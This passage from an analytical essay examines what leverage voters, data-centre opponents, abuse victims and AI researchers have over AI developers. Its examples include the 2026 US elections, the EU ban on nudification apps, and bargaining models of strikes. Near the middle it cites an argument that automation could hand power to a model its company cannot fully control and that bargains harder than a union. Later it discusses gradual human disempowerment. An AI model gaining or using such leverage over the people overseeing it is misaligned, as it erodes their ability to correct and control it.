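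Both groups then became less visible. They put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to HR NEWS's account of an analysis by The Intercept. The Intercept thought the industry had pulled back once it saw how voters felt about data centres and AI. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds. He won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

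Public First's results are weak evidence of voters' own leverage, because a developer paid for much of the campaign. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that half of the $80 million raised by the group's political arm came from Anthropic. This supports the rival explanation that some firms want rules. Democrats' success in running against technology companies is better evidence. They won control of Congress, and in Ohio, Sherrod Brown made opposition to data centres central to his campaign and defeated a sitting Republican senator.

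On Culpepper and Thelen's theory, companies that lose public trust should start to lose political fights. The new Congress will test this. Some of its members, including Celeste Maloy, are interested in catastrophic risks. Maloy, a Republican whom Public First supported, has proposed a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related dangers. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them, so opponents can block a law by winning at any one stage.

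### The European ban on nudification apps

Public anger has produced one AI ban in Europe. In January 2026, people on the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the European Commission opened an investigation, and X restricted the feature. EU legislators then prohibited AI systems that create such images without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

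The victims had evidence that anyone could understand, and few politicians wanted to defend the product. The images were also already illegal in many places, which made a ban on the tools easier to accept. The victims could not have won by leaving X, because other people could still upload their photographs.

Legislators added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, the same amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A harm that victims could see led to a ban within a year, while legislators delayed protection against harms that are harder to notice, such as biased lending decisions. The coalition that opposed the delay had no similarly shocking example to show the public.

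### Residents against data centres

Local residents have cost AI companies more than any other group described here. Frontier developers train and run their models in data centres, which need land, water and enormous amounts of electricity. American towns and counties can often refuse permission to build them. Fortune (2026), citing the tracking project Data Center Watch, reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 alone. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

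These figures exaggerate the damage if read as losses, because a delayed project may still go ahead. Developers cancelled 25 of the 2025 projects. Data Center Watch also relies on public documents and press reports, and WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) points out that disputes would have risen with the number of projects even if residents had become no more hostile. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives a much lower estimate. It reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027. The two counts probably differ because residents can delay a project without a formal ban, and many bans apply only to future projects.

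Residents organise more easily than users for the reasons Olson gave. A few thousand people live near a site, each has a lot to lose from noise or higher bills, and they can meet in the town hall. But a developer can often build somewhere else. If one town refuses, the company loses only the advantage of its first-choice site over its second, so residents' leverage grows as more towns refuse. By early 2026 there were opposition groups in 49 states. Texas, one of the main places for building data centres, later paused about 1,800 of them while it studied their effects on water, power and local communities, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

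On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted slightly different totals. Many measures cap a site's electricity demand, often at 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary data centres but rules out very large ones. Others protect farmland, pause approvals or require voter approval for large projects. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that residents of Piqua, Ohio, also removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta.

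None of the terms listed in National Law Review concerns how developers test, release or monitor their models. Local governments control land use, and few would have the expertise to assess a model. The companies' concessions are similar. An industry group responded to the November votes with a voluntary pledge to be transparent, invest in communities and avoid putting extra strain on local power and water.

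Fewer data centres might still reduce catastrophic risk by slowing AI down, but so far the effect looks small. In May 2026, with opposition already growing, the credit rating company Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by the six largest American cloud companies, according to Fortune. Developers are also adapting. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, around the size that many local caps permit. Existing sites may become more valuable as new ones become harder to build, so companies that already have plenty of computing power could gain from the restrictions, as the owners of large steam mills may have gained from the Factory Act.

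Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to turn opposition to data centres into leverage over AI safety. Their bill would stop companies from building AI data centres anywhere in the country until national safeguards ensure, among other things, that AI is safe and effective, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In Nash's terms, the bill would make the lack of a safety law very expensive for developers, giving them a reason to want one. When they announced the bill in March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either house.

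### Do AI safety groups need a mass movement?

Voters and courts are the most promising routes to rules on catastrophic risks, because a legislature or a judge can order every developer to test its models. Users who leave, families who claim damages and residents who block construction can usually win only a fix for their own problem. People worried about catastrophe therefore have to decide whether to build a popular movement around those problems or keep trying to persuade officials directly.

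Transformer makes the case for a public movement on AI. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First thinks that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres could attract many more. He says concern about AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it is "allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction from AI, calls these other issues "side roads" to the same destination.

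The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks AI safety groups' main strengths are their reputation for expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He also fears that a coalition with many causes would drop catastrophic risk when drafting a law. The demands that attract many supporters, such as a pause on data centres, do not necessarily make good policy.

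The evidence so far is mixed. Years of quiet expert advice helped produce SB 53, but companies got its audit requirement removed when few voters were paying attention. The eight states that sued OpenAI over harm to users also made a demand about self-improving models, which suggests that a popular cause can help advance a less popular one. But the chatbot laws and the nudification ban passed without requiring tests for catastrophic dangers.

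A coalition of residents, parents and safety groups would be most likely to break up when developers started to make concessions. A developer could pay for its own power plant, recycle its cooling water and give parents better controls without changing how it tests frontier models. Many residents and parents would then have what they wanted. Safety groups would keep their support only if they had already persuaded them to want the tests too, or had put both demands into a single bill.

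## Will advances in AI take this leverage away?

A strike hurts an employer because the work stops. If AI could do the strikers' jobs, the work would continue and they would have little to bargain with. Some writers expect most people to lose their hold over companies and governments in the same way. Their argument has three steps:

1. People can win concessions partly because companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers as well.
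2. AI can increasingly replace people in those roles.
3. Companies and states will therefore have less reason to concede anything, including safety standards.

### From workers to citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this argument to whole societies. People influence markets and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But companies and rulers also can't operate without people, so they have to keep them reasonably educated and cooperative. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who may refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

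People could lose this protection without any AI system rebelling. A company that refused to replace its staff with AI would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. People might grow richer while this happened. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly depend on AI to write and interpret the laws.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. In many countries with valuable natural resources, citizens are poorer than that wealth would suggest, partly because a government funded by oil gains little by educating people it doesn't need to tax. Drago and Laine expect a government funded by taxes from AI companies to have the same incentives. They suggest watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and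 a large rise would be a warning sign.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares the concern. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that democracy is "backstopped by the idea that the population as a whole is necessary" to the economy. He warned that if citizens lose that economic leverage, the implicit bargain behind democracy may stop working. He proposed heavier taxes on the new wealth, and told billionaires that if they opposed a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". That threat works only if the public still has enough power to impose a tax.

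### A walkout that costs the developer 5

AI researchers are trying to automate their own jobs. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that if they succeed, their leverage will disappear first, "then ours". Scott Alexander warns in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that self-improving AI could start making these researchers obsolete as soon as 2027.

The earlier bargaining example shows what the staff would lose. If a walkout costs the developer D and the staff G, the developer spends (D − G)/2 on safety. With costs of 40 and 10, it spends 15. Suppose AI can do most of the strikers' work, so that a walkout still costs the staff 10 but costs the developer only 5. Then (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5, and since safety spending can't be negative, the developer spends nothing. The staff have no leverage because a walkout would hurt them more than it would hurt the developer.

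| Situation | Cost to developer | Cost to staff | Formula | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| AI does most of the strikers' work | 5 | 10 | −2.5 | 0 |
| The same, with a strike fund that covers lost pay | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AI makes each researcher's work more valuable | 80 | 10 | 35 | 35 |

A strike fund helps only a little, because the staff can't win more than the developer stands to lose. In the last row, AI increases the staff's leverage because the developer still needs them.

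Employers have already considered using AI during a strike. When graduate students at Boston University stopped work in March 2024, a dean emailed faculty suggestions that included using generative AI to give feedback and run class discussions. The university denied that it meant to replace the strikers.

If a company automates its work, its managers might not gain the power that its staff lose. The essay *machine organizations*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that employees hold most of the power at OpenAI because they can stop working, and that automation would transfer this power to the model. A company that depended on a model it could not fully control might then find the model harder to bargain with than a union.

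### How much AI research has AI taken over?

By late 2026 AI was doing a lot of AI research, but developers still needed researchers. The best public evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

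Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR also saw signs that work AI does entirely alone will "play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

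In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who finishes in an hour may still wait days for an experiment to run.

Nobody knows how long researchers will remain necessary. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field.

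None of these figures measures how much a walkout would harm a developer. If AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers, a developer whose researchers left would lose much of the speed-up too. A better measure would be how much progress the developer's models could make while the researchers were away.

### More valuable before they are replaced

Workers can gain from automation until it is nearly complete. Amodei gives the example of farming, where better ploughs made workers more productive and raised their wages. When machines took over 90% of a job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Farm employment collapsed only when machines could do nearly everything. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages also rise at first and then collapse shortly before full automation.

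If AI research follows this course, researchers' leverage may not have peaked yet. But they would be unwise to wait for the peak, because they might recognise it only after it had passed. Amodei also expects people to have less time to adjust than farm workers did, and fewer other jobs to move to, because AI is improving quickly at many kinds of mental work.

Automation could also make a few researchers more powerful and their colleagues much less powerful. Suppose AI lets 100 people do research that once took 1,000. A strike by the other 900 would hardly matter, because the developer could keep going by paying the essential 100 enough to stay. There is some hope in Olson's theory, which implies that 100 people can organise more easily than 1,000. But those 100 would probably be the best paid and have the most shares to lose.

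Most technology workers have already lost leverage. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the labour organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine date the change to about 2022, when higher interest rates made employers less willing to spend on staff and many executives turned against employee activism. Technology staff at The New York Times later held a well-organised strike on Election Day but failed to disrupt the newspaper's operations. Workers can lose leverage for reasons other than automation, or find out during a strike that they had less than they thought.

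### Powers that do not depend on work

Many affected groups never had much leverage as workers. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed their mayor over a data centre without threatening to stop work, and bereaved parents can sue a developer whether or not they have jobs. Politicians compete for retired people's votes even though retired people earn no wages. Ownership also matters because people can live on shares, land or pensions after AI has taken over their work.

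Automation might even make voters more determined to regulate AI, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. But if Olson was right about the unemployed, they will find it hard to act together.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that legal rights need protection as well. If a government no longer relied on most people's work or taxes, it would lose less by restricting their freedoms, and AI surveillance could help it stop protests before they spread. This risk is serious but probably slower to develop, because a developer can automate a research job without asking anyone, whereas a democratic government that wanted to abolish elections would have to overcome courts, opponents and its own officials. Voters could still act during that time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of theories like Kulveit's, points out that such theories assume uninterrupted technological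 progress. Voters could interrupt that progress by electing a government that slowed AI down.

### What oil-rich states show

Resource wealth has affected countries very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, down from 263.

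Neither ruler depended much on his subjects' work, so such dependence cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in such states spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Their explanation supports the claim that leverage matters and shows that people can have leverage without being economically useful.

Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. The ruler would still have no economic reason to look after them and could return to repression once the danger had passed. AI could also identify rebels early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat them without the soldiers that even oil-rich rulers have always needed.

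Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a stable democracy with a capable, honest bureaucracy when it discovered oil, and its national investment fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. According to a 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strongly democratic did not. Existing democracies may therefore cope with AI wealth better than the comparison with oil first suggests. But AI could replace officials, soldiers and other workers, which Norway's oil industry did not do, so it could be a harder test for a democracy.

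### Can a temporary threat buy a lasting rule?

People who expect to lose leverage often conclude that they should use it now to win lasting rules, as the poor did in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote. Alexander gives AI employees similar advice. The LessWrong post *ai safety has 12 months left* gives a different reason to act within about a year. It argues that stock-market listings and competition will soon make it impossible to build safety into the industry. A reply rejects the post's further claim that safety researchers already have no leverage.

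A developer that also expects its staff to lose their leverage has a reason to hold out. Suppose staff can threaten a walkout this year but never again. The walkout would cost the developer 40 and the staff 10. They ask for a permanent rule that would cost the developer 15 a year, or 150 over ten years, ignoring interest, so the developer would rather endure the walkout. Nash's bargaining formula gives a settlement of 15 in total, or 1.5 a year. The staff can therefore use a one-year threat to secure a lasting rule, but not one as expensive as they asked for.

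Staff in this position should therefore look for rules that are easy to grant and hard to withdraw. A legal right to report dangers to a regulator might place very little burden on an honest developer, and would still be useful when most of the staff had gone. A requirement to delay every release would be a much greater burden, and the developer would have a strong reason to resist it now or get rid of it later.

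Groups could also try to preserve their leverage. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive rather than replacing them, and want ordinary people to control AI systems of their own. IPPR proposes seats for workers on company boards and a levy that would pay for union membership, training or legal help as people moved between jobs. These institutions could outlast any one dispute, although board seats would give workers little power at a company that employed very few of them.

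Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution would give the state leverage over its citizens if most of them came to live on payments funded by taxes on AI companies. People who depend on the state for their income have more to fear from a dispute with it than taxpayers who can threaten to withhold their taxes.

A lasting rule can also strengthen the wrong people. The columnist Pravin Kaushal notes in The Wire that Anthropic gave the unrestricted version of its most capable model only to a few vetted partners. He argues that the company that sets a safety standard tends to benefit most from it, and he would judge any such rule by whether it gives ordinary people more or less leverage. His test is useful for questions of power, but applying it could mean rejecting rules that save lives. For example, keeping a model's knowledge of biological weapons from the public reduces people's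 access to AI but may still be worth doing.

### Do rules outlast the power behind them?

Private promises have a poor record. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders had leverage because Facebook had offered them twice as much. Lovely recounts that they obtained contract clauses barring military use of DeepMind's technology and putting any future human-level AI under an independent ethics board. The board met once, in 2015. Two years later the founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after it raised their pay and their staff's. By 2024 Google was selling cloud services to Israel's military.

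The clauses were in a contract, so the founders had more than a voluntary pledge. But after the sale they worked for the company they would have had to challenge, and no outside body could challenge it for them.

Public laws have lasted better. Long after the black lung movement had broken up, federal inspectors still had to visit every underground coal mine, including the great majority that had no union. The inspectors had their own budget and legal powers, and could enter a mine without a strike. But union mines had fewer deaths, so the law did not replace everything miners lost when their union disappeared.

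The decline of American unions shows that a legal right can do little to preserve a group's power. American workers still have the right to organise, but Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that union membership has fallen to 6% of private-sector workers and is only 1.3% in professional and technical services. Nearly 70% of Americans approve of unions, so public sympathy has not been enough either. Andrias points to legal obstacles in the United States and notes that unions in much of Western Europe can bargain for a whole industry.

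This decline happened mostly before AI could do much office work, so it is not evidence about automation. But it does suggest that a rule that depends on people organising will weaken when they stop, even if nobody repeals it. AI staff who expect to be replaced should therefore prefer a rule that gives powers to an agency over one that gives rights only to them.

An agency needs a government that wants it to work. The US Labor Department's loosening of workplace rules and the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties show how easily that support can weaken. If AI weakens only workers, voters can still defend the agency after the workers are gone. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments will also stop needing their citizens, a law passed now could fail for the same reason as a union contract, and would mainly provide temporary protection.
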